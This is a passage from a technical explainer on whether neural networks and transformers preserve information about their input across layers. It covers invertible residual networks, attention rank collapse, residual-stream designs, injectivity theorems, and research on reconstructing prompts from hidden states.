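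The apparent loss of information with depth in the information plane may reflect the width of the layers. The layers line up from right to left, with the output layer holding the least information about the input, but in the original network they also shrink from ten neurons to three. A layer of $d$ neurons with 30 bins each has $30^d$ possible combinations, so narrow layers force more inputs to share one. Geiger describes a network that separates depth from width, with layers of 12, 3, 2, 12, 2 and 2 neurons. Throughout training, the estimate for the third layer was lower than for the fourth. True information about the input cannot rise from one layer to the next, so the estimates here followed the width of the layers. This is possible because bins or noise used only to analyze the third layer do not affect what the fourth layer receives.

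Measurements without this flaw show little loss before the output. In the small tanh network, the information stayed at 12 bits in most layers when the bins were as fine as the computer's numerical precision. In the wider quantised networks, only the last layer was visibly below the maximum. Geiger adds that convolutional layers, the main component of many image networks, appear to be invertible on the data that researchers have tested, and that networks designed to be invertible also perform well. A network therefore does not need to discard information about its input to predict well.

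These results come mostly from classifiers with small inputs, so they cannot establish that a language model preserves a long prompt. The argument also does not hold for a single position, since attention lets information move elsewhere. But the results do remove the main theoretical reason to expect that information about the prompt must be lost. In these networks, the arrangement of the states changes reliably with depth. Inputs with the same label lie closer together in later layers, and the details that distinguish them make up a smaller share of the differences between states. A decoder therefore needs more precision to recover those details from a late layer than from an early one, even when all of them are still there.

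## What residual connections preserve

In the small tanh networks in the bottleneck dispute, each layer's output replaces its input, so any detail a layer doesn't pass on is lost. A residual network instead adds each layer's output to its input, using a skip connection to carry the input around the layer.

Whether a layer with a residual connection preserves its input depends on what the layer adds, because the update can cancel that input.

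### When addition can be undone

A residual layer computes $y = x + f(x)$. The skip connection passes $x$ to the sum unchanged, but whether $x$ can be recovered from $y$ depends on $f$. If $f(x) = 0.5x$, then $y = 1.5x$, and dividing by 1.5 recovers the input. If $f(x) = -x$, then $y = 0$ for every input, and the input can't be recovered.

The Lipschitz constant of $f$ separates the two. It is the smallest number $L$ for which

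$$\lVert f(x) - f(x')\rVert \le L\,\lVert x - x'\rVert$$

holds for every pair of inputs. Suppose two inputs gave the same output, so that $x + f(x) = x' + f(x')$. Then $x - x' = f(x') - f(x)$, and $f$ would have to move the two inputs exactly as far apart as they already were. If $L$ is below 1, that is impossible unless $x = x'$, so the layer is injective. The constant is 0.5 for $f(x) = 0.5x$ and exactly 1 for $f(x) = -x$, which shows that the condition cannot be relaxed to include 1.

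Behrmann, Grathwohl and colleagues (2018), in *Invertible Residual Networks*, used this condition to build image classifiers that can run backwards. There is no general formula for the inverse, but repeated guessing finds it. Start with $x^{(0)} = y$ and compute

$$x^{(k+1)} = y - f(x^{(k)}).$$

For $f(x) = 0.5x$ and an input of 2, the output $x + f(x)$ is 3, and the successive guesses for the input are 3, 1.5, 2.25, 1.875 and 2.0625. The error halves at every step. In general, each step multiplies the error by at most $L$.

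The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If $f(x) = 3x$, the constant is 3, yet the layer's output $y = x + f(x) = 4x$ is easy to invert. The guessing procedure fails in this case because its guesses move further from the true input. For an input of 1, it produces 4, −8, 28 and so on.

Behrmann and colleagues enforced the condition by rescaling the weights during training, which reduced accuracy only slightly. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the unconstrained network misclassified 6.69% of test images. The error rate was 6.78% when the norm of each weight matrix was limited to 0.9, and 8.71% when the limit was 0.5.

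They also tried to invert the unconstrained networks. The procedure recovered the inputs of a network trained on handwritten digits, but not those of networks trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. This failure alone would not prove that information was lost, as the case of $3x$ shows. However, the singular values of the CIFAR-10 networks, which measure how much a network stretches or shrinks small changes to its input, also suggested that those networks were not invertible. The researchers concluded that an ordinary residual network can happen to be invertible, but that this is unlikely and hard to predict.

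Even a guaranteed inverse may be of little use if the states are read with limited precision. A layer with constant $L$ can shrink the distance between two states by a factor of up to $1/(1-L)$. For $L = 0.9$ that is a factor of ten, so ten such layers could shrink the distance by a factor of ten billion, though the states would remain distinct.

Nothing in the ordinary training of a language model keeps $L$ below 1. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) applies the theorem to attention, but to construct a special invertible kind. There is one reason to expect the condition to become easier to meet in later layers. In most current models, a layer first rescales the state $h$ to a fixed length, usually $\sqrt d$ for a vector of $d$ entries, and computes its update from the result, so the update depends only on the direction of $h$. If the feed-forward computation after rescaling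 has constant $K$, then the rescaling and the computation together have a constant of at most $K\sqrt d/r$ on states of length at least $r$. In Llama-3.1-8B, $\sqrt d$ is 64, so the feed-forward step is injective on states longer than $64K$. The residual stream usually lengthens from layer to layer, which lowers the bound $K\sqrt d/r$, though $K$ may be large in a trained model.

### A classifier that discards nothing before its last stage

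Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018), in *i-RevNet*, built an image classifier whose layers are invertible whatever function they compute. They split the channels of each layer into two halves, $a$ and $b$, and computed

$$a' = b, \qquad b' = a + F(b).$$

To invert the layer, one reads $b$ directly from $a'$, then subtracts $F(b)$ from $b'$ to get $a$. $F$ can discard almost all the information in its input, because the layer also passes that input on unchanged. A plain residual layer, by contrast, adds $f(x)$ to its only copy of $x$. The researchers also replaced the steps that normally shrink an image with steps that rearrange its pixels into additional channels.

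On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, the invertible network matched a standard residual network's error rate of 24.7%, but it needed 181 million parameters, compared with the standard network's 26 million. A version with 29 million parameters had an error rate of 26.7%, while a similar network of that size with some non-invertible steps reached 25.2%. The researchers attributed the gap to narrower early layers and limited tuning.

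Every layer of this network before the final averaging and projection onto classes keeps all the information about the image, and the network still classifies new photographs well. This is a counterexample to Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's claim that deep networks generalise because their layers compress the input. Darlow and Storkey (2020), in *What Information Does a ResNet Compress?*, reply that reversible layers may gradually separate relevant from irrelevant details, so that the final step can drop the irrelevant ones. But this reply gives up the claim that the layers before the final step compress the input. Everyone agrees that the output is compressed, since a choice among 1,000 classes carries at most 10 bits.

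Jacobsen and colleagues found that deeper layers of the network separated the classes better and placed images of the same class closer together, as in ordinary classifiers. The final representation responded very unevenly to small changes in the image, and many directions of change hardly affected it. Rounding errors did not spoil the exact inverse, but changes in those directions would be hard to recover with a decoder that learned the inverse from examples.

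### Attention without a skip connection

Attention computes weighted averages, and repeated averaging makes the vectors at different positions more alike. *Attention is Not All You Need* (2021) shows that pure attention loses rank doubly exponentially with depth. The rank is the number of independent directions among the vectors at all positions. When it falls to one, every position holds a multiple of the same vector, and the differences between tokens are lost.

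The speed of the collapse follows from how attention forms its averages. Without a skip connection or a causal mask, the new states at positions $i$ and $k$ differ by

$$\sum_j (A_{ij} - A_{kj})\,W_V h_j .$$

Suppose all the old states lie within a small distance $\delta$ of one another. The two queries then differ by about $\delta$, as do the keys, so the weights $A_{ij}$ and $A_{kj}$ differ by about $\delta^2$. The value vectors that these weights multiply also differ from one another by about $\delta$, so the new distance is of order $\delta^3$. Ignoring constants, a distance of 0.1 falls to 0.001 after one layer, to $10^{-9}$ after two and to $10^{-27}$ after three.

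With a causal mask, the collapse can be slower. Suppose there are two positions, the first can attend only to itself, the second attends equally to both, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ leave vectors unchanged. The first state never changes, and the second moves halfway towards it at every layer. After 32 layers, the difference between them has shrunk by a factor of $2^{32}$, about four billion. An ideal observer could still recover the second token, but if the states were stored as 32-bit numbers near 1, rounding would have erased the difference.

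In this example, a skip connection prevents the loss that attention alone would cause by adding each layer's input back to its output. The first state now doubles at every layer, and the difference between the two states grows by half. Relative to the size of the states, the difference shrinks by only a quarter per layer. After 32 layers it is still about one part in 10,000, which 32-bit numbers represent easily. Real models also have feed-forward steps and uneven attention weights, so these figures don't apply to them.

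### Measurements in image networks

Darlow and Storkey measured how much information about an image survives in a trained residual network. They trained a classifier on 32-by-32-pixel photographs and then a separate decoder, PixelCNN++, which predicts an image one pixel at a time. The decoder gave them a lower bound on the mutual information, up to a constant.

They repeated this at several stages of training. In all three layers they tracked, the bound first rose and then fell, by 267 nats in the earliest layer, 120 in the next and about 67 in the last. (A nat is 1.44 bits.) The largest fall amounts to about an eighth of a bit for each of the image's 3,072 colour values. The new images they drew from the decoder late in training varied more in features such as background colour but still showed the right kind of object. No skip connection bypasses these three layers, so later layers could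 not have retrieved a detail that one of them had lost.

This fall in the bound does not necessarily mean that the network erased information. The bound also falls when a layer's contents become harder for the decoder to read, and Darlow and Storkey describe their estimate as a measure of usable information. They also trained the same architecture as an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input. Everything in the image is relevant to that task, yet the bound still fell, by 732 nats in the earliest layer. They suggest that the network may have given up some information for a representation that is easier to decode. These figures also describe change over training, not loss from one layer to the next.

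The 2026 study by Spiridonov and colleagues does compare layers of fully trained networks, although its curves make the result look broader than it is. For each convolution, they took one small patch of the activity its filters cover from each of 40,000 images, and trained the linear decoder to reconstruct the patch from the convolution's output. The score, $R^2$, is the share of the patches' variance that the decoder recovers on 8,000 other images.

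The scores fell with depth in most of the nine networks, but depth often predicted them poorly. The rank correlation between depth and score was −0.97 in VGG16, which repeats one type of layer, but only −0.28 and not statistically significant in ResNet50, whose layer types alternate. A ratio that the researchers call effective compression predicted the scores better. It is the number of independent directions that make up 98% of the variance in a layer's input patches, divided by the number of channels in its output. Layers with a ratio below 1 had scores near 1 at any depth.

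Four layers of ResNet50 each reduce 1,152 input values to 128 channels, but their scores were 0.52, 0.85, 0.52 and 0.38. Their effective compression was 6.9, 3.5, 6.8 and 7.6. The second layer's patches varied in fewer directions, so the same 128 channels could capture more of their variation.

The researchers then replaced each layer's weights with random ones and kept its input the same. If training taught layers to discard input, the trained weights should score much lower than the random ones. They scored lower on average in 10 of 13 networks, but the gap was at most 0.103 and usually far smaller. The low scores in deep layers therefore come mostly from the shape of the layer and the variety of its input. Training still has an indirect influence, because the random layer still received patches that trained layers had produced.

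Each of these scores compares a convolution's output with its own input, which may already lack much of the image or hold it in another form, so the scores do not measure how much of the image a deep layer contains. The decoder also receives the convolution's output without the skip connection around it. If a residual branch computes $f(x) = 0$, a decoder can recover nothing from the branch, although $x + f(x)$ is still exactly $x$. A branch that computes $f(x) = -x$ gets a perfect score of 1, even though the sum is zero. For networks with skip connections, the study measures what passes through the branches but does not test what the stream preserves.

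### Dilution in a transformer

The usual complaint about a language model's residual stream is dilution. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Attention Residuals* that a standard model adds all layer outputs with equal weight, so the sum grows with depth and each layer's contribution becomes a smaller part of it.

A model with 32 layers adds 64 updates to the embedding, one from each attention step and one from each feed-forward step. Suppose that the embedding and all the updates have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. The final state then has length $\sqrt{65} \approx 8.06$, and the embedding's share of that length is

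$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{65}} \approx 12\%.$$

Nothing has been lost, however. No update has a component along the embedding's direction, so projecting the state onto that direction returns the embedding exactly. Rescaling the state makes the projection 8 times smaller, but a linear probe can compensate with a weight 8 times larger.

The updates also don't need to be exactly perpendicular to the embedding for it to be recoverable. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions have a typical overlap of 1/64. If the 64 updates pointed in random directions, their overlaps with the embedding would add up to about 0.125, compared with 1 for the embedding itself. Among 128,000 random candidate embeddings, the right one would have an overlap of about 1 with the state, and the others would have at most about 0.55. Real embeddings and updates are not random, but the example shows that an embedding can be easy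 to recover even when it accounts for a small share of the state's length.

Information can be lost when layers reuse directions. A model with 4,096 dimensions could give the embedding and each of 64 updates only 63 dimensions of its own, so some sharing is likely. Suppose one coordinate holds $d$, which is 1 if the system prompt asks for false answers and 0 otherwise, and a later layer adds an unrelated bit $s$ to the same coordinate. $d$ can still be recovered from a total of 0 or 2, but a total of 1 is ambiguous. If both bits are random, half a bit of information about $d$ remains. If the state also holds $s$ in another coordinate, a decoder can subtract it and recover $d$ completely. Later layers therefore overwrite a feature only when they cancel it or add something to its directions that can't be recovered from the rest of the state.

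Rounding can also erase a feature. The 16-bit format common in language models keeps about eight significant binary digits, so a coordinate with a value near 300 can change only in steps of 2. This matters mainly in the few coordinates with massive activations.

The residual stream's growth makes it harder for a layer to erase information. In *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) explain that even updates at right angles to the stream lengthen it, and that only updates that consistently point against the stream would keep it from growing. An update of a given size changes the direction of a long state less than that of a short one, so late layers have less influence. Each layer also computes its update from a rescaled state, which doesn't directly indicate the original length. An update that exactly cancels a feature in a state of length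 10 removes only half of it from a state of length 20 that points the same way. The layer could cancel more of the feature if some other coordinate indicated the length, but by default some of it remains.

Growth in the residual stream's norm does not prove that early features survive, because a layer can cancel one small component while the total norm increases. But dilution weakens late updates as much as early ones. Late layers that barely change the stream's direction also have little ability to overwrite it.

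### Designs that keep early states within reach

Several recent designs replace the single running sum. Hyper-Connections, which Defa Zhu and colleagues proposed in 2024, give every position several parallel streams. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) writes the update as

$$X_{l+1} = B_l X_l + C_l F_l(A_l X_l),$$

where each row of $X_l$ is one stream. $A_l$ combines the streams into the layer's input, $C_l$ distributes its output among them, and $B_l$ mixes the old streams. An early state can stay in one stream while the layers write to the others.

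The mixing step brings back the problem that simple addition had solved. If every $B_l$ enlarged the streams by 10%, they would be about 450 times larger after 64 steps. *mHC* (2025) reports that unconstrained mixing made training unstable, and it restricts $B_l$ to matrices with no negative entries whose rows and columns each add up to 1. These matrices and their products leave the average of the streams unchanged. The mixing can still be non-invertible, because the constraint allows a matrix that replaces every stream with the average of all of them. The DeepSeek-V4 models use this constrained version.

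Attention Residuals, the design of Chen and colleagues, stores layer outputs separately. As Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals*, write it, the input to layer $l$ is

$$h_l = \alpha_{0\to l}\,v_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{l-1}\alpha_{i\to l}\,v_i,$$

where $v_0$ is the embedding and $v_i$ is the output of layer $i$. The weights add up to 1. They come from comparing a learned query for layer $l$ with each stored vector, so they depend on the content. The embedding remains in storage unaltered, and any later layer can give it a large weight. To save memory, most implementations add up the outputs within blocks of layers and store one sum per block. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model that does this for every four transformer layers, and Qin and colleagues name Kimi K3 as another large model with Attention Residuals.

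In an ordinary model, an attention head at layer 21 can copy only what earlier positions hold at that depth. If the outputs of earlier layers are stored, the head instead reads a new mixture of them at each earlier position, and this mixture can again give weight to what the position held at layer 2. An instruction held at the system prompt's positions could therefore become easy to copy again after several layers in which it was harder to copy.

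González-Martínez, Nazari and colleagues (2026), in *Depth Memory*, treat all these designs as ways to write to a memory and read from it. Their own version keeps the ordinary stream and adds a matrix of fixed size. Each layer writes its output to the matrix under a key, and the matrix is the best linear fit from keys to outputs so far. Later layers query it and add the answer to their input. The table gives the perplexities they measured on held-out text. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average prediction error, so lower is better.)

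| Design | What each position carries from layer to layer | 400 million parameters | 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary residual stream | One running sum | 12.73 | 9.48 |
| Constrained Hyper-Connections | Four streams, mixed at each step | 12.23 | 9.25 |
| Attention Residuals, in blocks | The embedding and one sum per block | 12.12 | 9.26 |
| Linear Depth Memory | One running sum and a matrix | 12.08 | 9.15 |

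All three alternatives beat the ordinary stream. Qin and colleagues found the same with larger models. To reach the same training loss, an ordinary model needed 1.30 times as much computation as constrained Hyper-Connections and 1.35 times as much as Attention Residuals. It needed 1.58 times as much as the team's own extension, which retrieves earlier outputs through several parallel heads.

The gains do not necessarily mean that ordinary models lose early information, because they would also appear if the running sum held everything in a form that is hard for later layers to separate. The gains are also modest. The best result in the table improves prediction by about 0.08 bits per token in the smaller model and 0.05 in the larger one. These figures are averages over all tokens, which can hide large effects on a few, such as a token that depends on a distant instruction.

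Part of the gain does not come from access to early states. *Multi-Stream Residual Computation in Diffusion Language Models* (Alimaskina, Kazarian and colleagues, 2026) tested Hyper-Connections in models that fill in masked words in parallel. Two streams lowered perplexity by 5.71%, but a single stream with a learned strength for each update lowered it by 2.50%. In Qin and colleagues' design, most of the advantage over Attention Residuals disappeared when they removed a component that blends in the outputs of neighbouring tokens. In the smaller models of González-Martínez and colleagues, storing every layer's output separately gave a worse perplexity (12.35) than storing sums over blocks (12.12).

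González-Martínez and colleagues also tested models without the ordinary residual stream. These models did worse than a standard transformer, both when layers received only what they retrieved from the matrix and when each layer's output replaced the stream. The explicit memory helped when it supplemented the stream but could not replace it.

The most direct evidence that early states are useful late comes from interventions by Alimaskina and colleagues on a two-stream model with 16 layers. After the first layer, one stream changed little through the middle of the network, where it accounted for 6% of reads and 3% of writes. Later layers then began to read it again. When the researchers replaced this stream's contents at the ninth layer with what the same positions had held after the first layer, the prediction error rose by at most 0.006. Swapping the contents between positions raised the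 error far more, so the stream held details specific to each token.

The other stream collected information from the context. The researchers masked a visible word that helped predict a missing one, then restored only this stream at the missing word's position. This undid 5.9% of the harm to the prediction early in the network and 88.9% by the ninth layer. So the model kept an early state at each position while moving useful context between positions over the same layers.

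The pattern was weaker in models that predict the next token, as chatbots do. With two streams, those models kept reading the quieter stream throughout the middle layers, and with three or four, the early state began to change sooner. An ordinary model might preserve early states similarly in some directions of its single stream, but this is harder to test because an experimenter would first have to find those directions.

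## Reconstructing prompts from hidden states

An ordinary residual layer can map two different vectors to the same output, but a language model's input is limited to sequences of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, up to some maximum length, so the number of possible prompts is enormous but finite. Projecting a plane onto a line merges infinitely many points, but a thousand points scattered at random over the plane will almost certainly all land in different places on the line.

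Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved a theorem of this kind for decoder-only transformers, which are language models with causal attention. Let $r(s;\theta)$ be the last-layer state at the last position of prompt $s$, in a model with parameters $\theta$. If the initial parameters are random and $\theta_T$ are the parameters after $T$ training steps, then with probability one

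$$s \neq s' \implies r(s;\theta_T) \neq r(s';\theta_T)$$

for all pairs of prompts. A single vector therefore determines the whole prompt, including a system prompt hundreds of tokens back. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, gives a version for each layer separately.

### Why two prompts almost never share a state

In a toy model with two parameters, $a$ and $b$, a prompt consists of two tokens, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1, and the final state is the number $ax_1 + bx_2$. The four possible prompts have the states 0, $a$, $b$ and $a+b$. Two of these coincide only if $a=0$, $b=0$, $a=b$ or $a=-b$. These conditions define four lines in the $(a, b)$ plane. Lines have no area, so values of $a$ and $b$ drawn at random from a continuous distribution give all four prompts different states with probability one.

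In a transformer, the parameters that cause collisions have a much more complicated shape, but the proof shows that they too fill no volume. It starts from the fact that the network is real-analytic in its parameters: near any setting of the parameters, a convergent power series gives its output exactly. This is true of each component, including the embeddings, the attention weights, the normalisation and the usual activation functions, and it remains true when a network adds, multiplies and chains them. For two prompts $s$ and $s'$, the squared distance

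$$h(\theta) = \lVert r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta)\rVert^2$$

is then real-analytic as well. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of zero volume. It cannot be zero over a whole region and positive elsewhere, as ReLU is.

One parameter setting that gives the two prompts different states is enough to rule out "zero everywhere". Nikolaou and colleagues construct one by hand. If the prompts differ in their last token or their length, they switch off the layers, which leaves the last state as an embedding plus a position vector, and choose different vectors for the two cases. If the prompts differ only earlier, they make one attention head attend almost entirely to the first position where the prompts differ and copy the token there. Each pair of prompts therefore shares a state only on a set of parameter settings with zero volume. Because there are finitely many pairs,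 the union of these sets also has zero volume, and random initial parameters avoid it with probability one.

Training might still move the parameters into the collision set. In the toy model, suppose the loss is $a^2/2$, so its gradient is $a$. Gradient descent with a step size of 1 replaces $a$ with $a - a = 0$ from every starting point, so every run lands on one of the four lines. With a step size of 0.1, it replaces $a$ with $0.9a$, which is zero only if $a$ was already zero.

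The last part of the proof shows that transformer training resembles the second case. A training step with step size $\eta$ and loss $\mathcal L$ is the map $\theta \mapsto \theta - \eta\nabla\mathcal L(\theta)$, which is also real-analytic. The determinant of its matrix of derivatives measures how much the step stretches or shrinks small volumes. The researchers find one setting where this determinant is not zero, so it is non-zero almost everywhere, and the step cannot squeeze a region of positive volume into a set of zero volume. After any finite number of steps, the parameters still have a continuous distribution, so the probability that they lie in the collision set remains zero. The argument also covers training on small batches, whatever examples they contain.

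### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem assumes real-analytic activation functions, step sizes between 0 and 1, and exact arithmetic on real numbers. The first assumption is realistic, since all 18 models that Nikolaou and colleagues checked, including Llama-3, Qwen-3 and DeepSeek-V3, use such functions. Actual training departs from the other conditions. Von Strauss argues that the result extends to Adam, a widely used refinement of gradient descent, but not to training that clips gradients or updates parameters in low precision, both of which are common. Parameters on a computer can also take only finitely many values, so the theorem suggests that collisions are rare there but does not rule them out.

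It is possible to build a model in which different prompts produce the same hidden states. If two tokens have exactly the same embedding, swapping one for the other leaves every hidden state unchanged. Two identical position vectors can also give different prompts the same states if the rest of the model ignores position. Rounding can also make different hidden states identical.

A bigger limitation for the question of what survives is that the theorem guarantees no minimum distance between the hidden states of different prompts. If $a = 1$ and $b = 10^{-12}$ in the toy model, the second token changes only the twelfth decimal place of the state. The theorem also holds for an untrained network with random weights. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the theorem, under the same assumptions, to a model's next-token probabilities. When a model answers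 "False" to the question about Tokyo, the exact probabilities of every token would then identify the entire prompt.

### Searching for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in trained models. They sampled 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text, Python code and a mixed collection called The Pile, and compared the last-token states of all pairs, about 5 billion. They counted any distance below about $10^{-6}$ as a collision and found none in any of six models. The table gives the distance between the two closest prompts in three of the models.

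| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |

(Elsewhere the paper gives 1.274 for the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B as well, which does not affect the conclusion.) The closest pairs they inspected were pieces of code that typically differed only in a few line breaks at the end. In a harder test, they appended every token in the vocabulary to each of the ten prompts with the closest states. This gave more than 343 billion pairs for Gemma3-1B, again without a collision.

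To test the effect of earlier context more directly, they took 10,000 passages of 50 tokens from Wikipedia and added the same ending to each, "Complete this: The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". The predicted word was always "dog". Because the ending was the same, any difference between the last-token states must have come from the passage. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between two states was 0.046 at the first layer, 0.733 at the middle layer and 6.227 at the last. Some information about the passage therefore reached the last position and remained there through the last layer, although it did not change the predicted word. The distances do not measure how much information survived, because the states could all differ even if they recorded only a rough summary of each passage.

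The distances in these tests grow with depth, but so does the length of the states. Von Strauss separated the two effects in Llama-3 and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. For each of up to 100,000 prompts, he measured the distance from its state to the nearest state of another prompt, then took the 1st percentile of these distances. This value grew with depth, but stayed roughly constant when divided by the average length of the states in the same layer. Later layers therefore separate prompts more widely mainly because their states are longer. The wider separation helps against noise of a fixed size, but not against floating-point rounding, because rounding error grows in proportion to the number being rounded.

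Von Strauss also divided the distance between two prompts by the number of positions at which their tokens differ. This ratio fell as prompts became longer, which he interprets as a sign that long prompts are harder to tell apart. But he sampled the pairs at random, and two unrelated texts differ at nearly every position, so the ratio would fall with length even if the distances did not change. It therefore provides little evidence about the effect of changing one token in a long prompt.

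When von Strauss rounded the states of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to 8 bits per entry, all prompts remained distinct. At 4 bits, 1,713 pairs collided, mostly in the deeper layers. His rounding method may be part of the reason. It spaces the levels evenly across a range set by the largest entry in the layer, and Llama models have a few massive activations, far larger than the other entries. With only about 16 levels, most of the ordinary entries may round to zero.

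### Recovering a prompt one token at a time

Every prompt has its own state, but this does not provide a way to recover the prompt from the state. A 20-token prompt for GPT-2, which has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, is one of about $10^{94}$ possibilities, too many to test. SIPIT, the algorithm of Nikolaou and colleagues, avoids testing them all by using the states at all positions.

Suppose the vocabulary is a, b and c, the hidden prompt is "ab", and each state is a single number. The observed states are 0.7 at the first position and 0.4 at the second. Because attention is causal, the first state depends only on the first token. Running the model on a, b and c alone gives 0.7, 0.1 and 0.5, so the first token is a. Running it on aa, ab and ac gives 0.9, 0.4 and 0.6 at the second position, so the second token is b. This takes at most six tests, three for each position. A 20-token GPT-2 prompt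 would take at most about a million.

SIPIT usually needs to test far fewer tokens. It uses gradients to find an input vector that produces a state close to the observed one, then tests tokens in order of how close their embeddings are to that vector. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from the states of GPT-2 Small, in 28 seconds per prompt on average. Testing tokens in random order also succeeded but took over an hour. In Llama-3.1-8B with weights rounded to 4 bits, SIPIT recovered all 50 test prompts of 10 tokens and tried only about 0.2% of the vocabulary for each token. Recovery from the last layer of GPT-2 took only slightly longer than from the first.

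These results show that the full set of states retains the prompt, at least for short prompts, but not that the last-token state alone does. At each step SIPIT already has the earlier tokens, so the current state only has to identify one more. If a network had no attention, every state would depend only on the token at its own position. SIPIT would still recover every prompt perfectly, even though the last state would contain nothing about any earlier token. Nikolaou and colleagues state clearly that SIPIT needs the states at every position, and they leave recovery from the last state alone to future work. Later papers sometimes miss this distinction. For example, *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (Bell, 2026) describes SIPIT as reconstructing a prompt from its last-token state.

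### When the search fails

Two other studies recovered prompts from the states at every position, with less success, and their errors show how much the result depends on the search. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) used 10-token prompts and the last layer of GPT-2 Small. Like SIPIT, its method adjusts an input vector until it reproduces the observed state, but it looks for a matching token only once, at the end. With up to 1,000 steps and the 2,000 nearest tokens as candidates, it recovered 66.9% of prompts exactly. Increasing these limits to 2,000 steps and 10,000 tokens raised the share to 97.5%. On a set of 100 prompts, SIPIT recovered every prompt and was at least 27 times as fast.

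The most common errors involved words such as "the", "and" and "of". These words are easy to guess from context, but their embeddings lie close together, so a small error in the vector leads to the wrong word even though the hidden states contain the information needed to identify the right one. An attacker can check each result without knowing the original text by running the recovered prompt through the model and comparing the resulting states with the original ones. By the end of a prompt, the accumulated mismatch for wrong recoveries was about ten billion times as large as for correct ones.

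In *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) tried to recover all the tokens of a prompt at once from Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers. Their prompts were instructions of up to 63 tokens. The F1 score in the table measures the overlap between the recovered and true tokens, where 100 is a perfect match.

| Layer | Prompts recovered exactly | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 52.6% | 88.2 |
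| 8 | 48.2% | 82.6 |
| 16 | 31.7% | 69.1 |
| 24 | 27.4% | 75.3 |
| 32 | 4.0% | 56.0 |

At least part of the decline in F1 score with depth comes from the difficulty of the search rather than from a loss of information. The score rises between layers 16 and 24, even though the full set of states cannot gain information from one layer to the next. Dong and colleagues suspect that the optimisation stalled at layer 16. Gradients also became enormous when they optimised the input directly through eight layers, so they had to change their method for the deeper ones. Even so, they recovered most of a 4,112-token medical query from the middle layer of Llama-3-8B, with an F1 score of 86.9.

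### How much one vector can hold

Recovery from all positions has plenty of room, because every additional token brings a whole new vector with it. The last-token state alone has a fixed size. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, give a simple upper limit on the number of tokens $n$ that a vector can encode. If it has $d$ entries of $b$ bits each, and the vocabulary has $|\mathcal V|$ tokens, then

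$$n \le \frac{d\,b}{\log_2 |\mathcal V|}.$$

A hidden state in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 entries of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits in total. An arbitrary token from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes about 17 bits, so a state can hold at most about 3,860 arbitrary tokens. There are more prompts of 3,900 tokens than there are possible states, so some of those prompts must end in the same state. The model accepts prompts of more than 100,000 tokens.

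This limit means that injectivity cannot hold for all prompts in the model as it actually runs. That does not contradict the theorem, which assumes numbers with unlimited precision. Real prompts of this length need not collide, because nearly all sequences of 3,900 arbitrary tokens are gibberish, and ordinary text takes fewer bits per token because much of it is predictable.

To see how much of this capacity a model can use, Kuratov and colleagues optimised a single input vector for each text until a frozen Llama-3.1-8B could reproduce the text from it. The model could reproduce up to 1,568 tokens from books, with at least 99% of them correct, and 792 tokens of random words. By their estimate, the vector supplied about 4,900 bits for the book texts, or 7% of its nominal capacity. *Progressive Cramming* (2026) found that the model reconstructing the text limits how much fits. Optimising a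 vector only to reproduce one text shows how much a vector of this size can hold. A model doesn't compute its hidden states for that purpose when it reads a prompt, so the experiment doesn't show what they normally contain.

### Decoding a single state

In *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, Badger (2026) froze an ordinary language model, took its last-layer hidden state at the last position, and trained a second network to regenerate the whole input from that state. For a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the second network recovered 35% of the tokens in 16-token inputs, 11% in 64-token inputs and 5% in 512-token inputs. Results for a small Qwen model were almost the same. Limited capacity cannot explain the low recovery, because the Llama model's state has room for about 1,900 arbitrary tokens at 16 bits per entry.

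To check whether the decoders were too weak, Badger applied the same procedure to autoencoders he had trained. With 512 tokens, a new decoder recovered 34% of the tokens from a frozen transformer autoencoder, compared with 43% for the autoencoder's own decoder. In an architecture without attention, the figures were 77% and 92%. The new decoders therefore recovered most of what the original decoders could. The same procedure recovered 5.0% of the tokens from a transformer of the same size trained to predict the next token, and 4.7% from one with random weights.

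Badger's experiments suggest that his decoders could extract little information about the input from language-model states. He goes further and concludes that the states contain little of it. But an autoencoder learns to store its input in a form that a decoder can read, and next-token training creates no such pressure, so the same content may be much harder to extract from a language model. Badger's definitions allow for this, since he notes that practically every model is injective on a finite set of inputs but counts a model as invertible only if someone can find its inverse with a reasonable amount of computation. His limit was about 96 hours on one V100, an older graphics processor. He therefore measured something closer to usable information than to Shannon information.

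Bell found a similar contrast in GPT-2. A decoder with 57 million parameters, trained on 500,000 examples, recovered 7.8% of tokens and no complete prompts when given a single hidden state. A similar decoder given the states at every position recovered 94% of 32-token prompts exactly.

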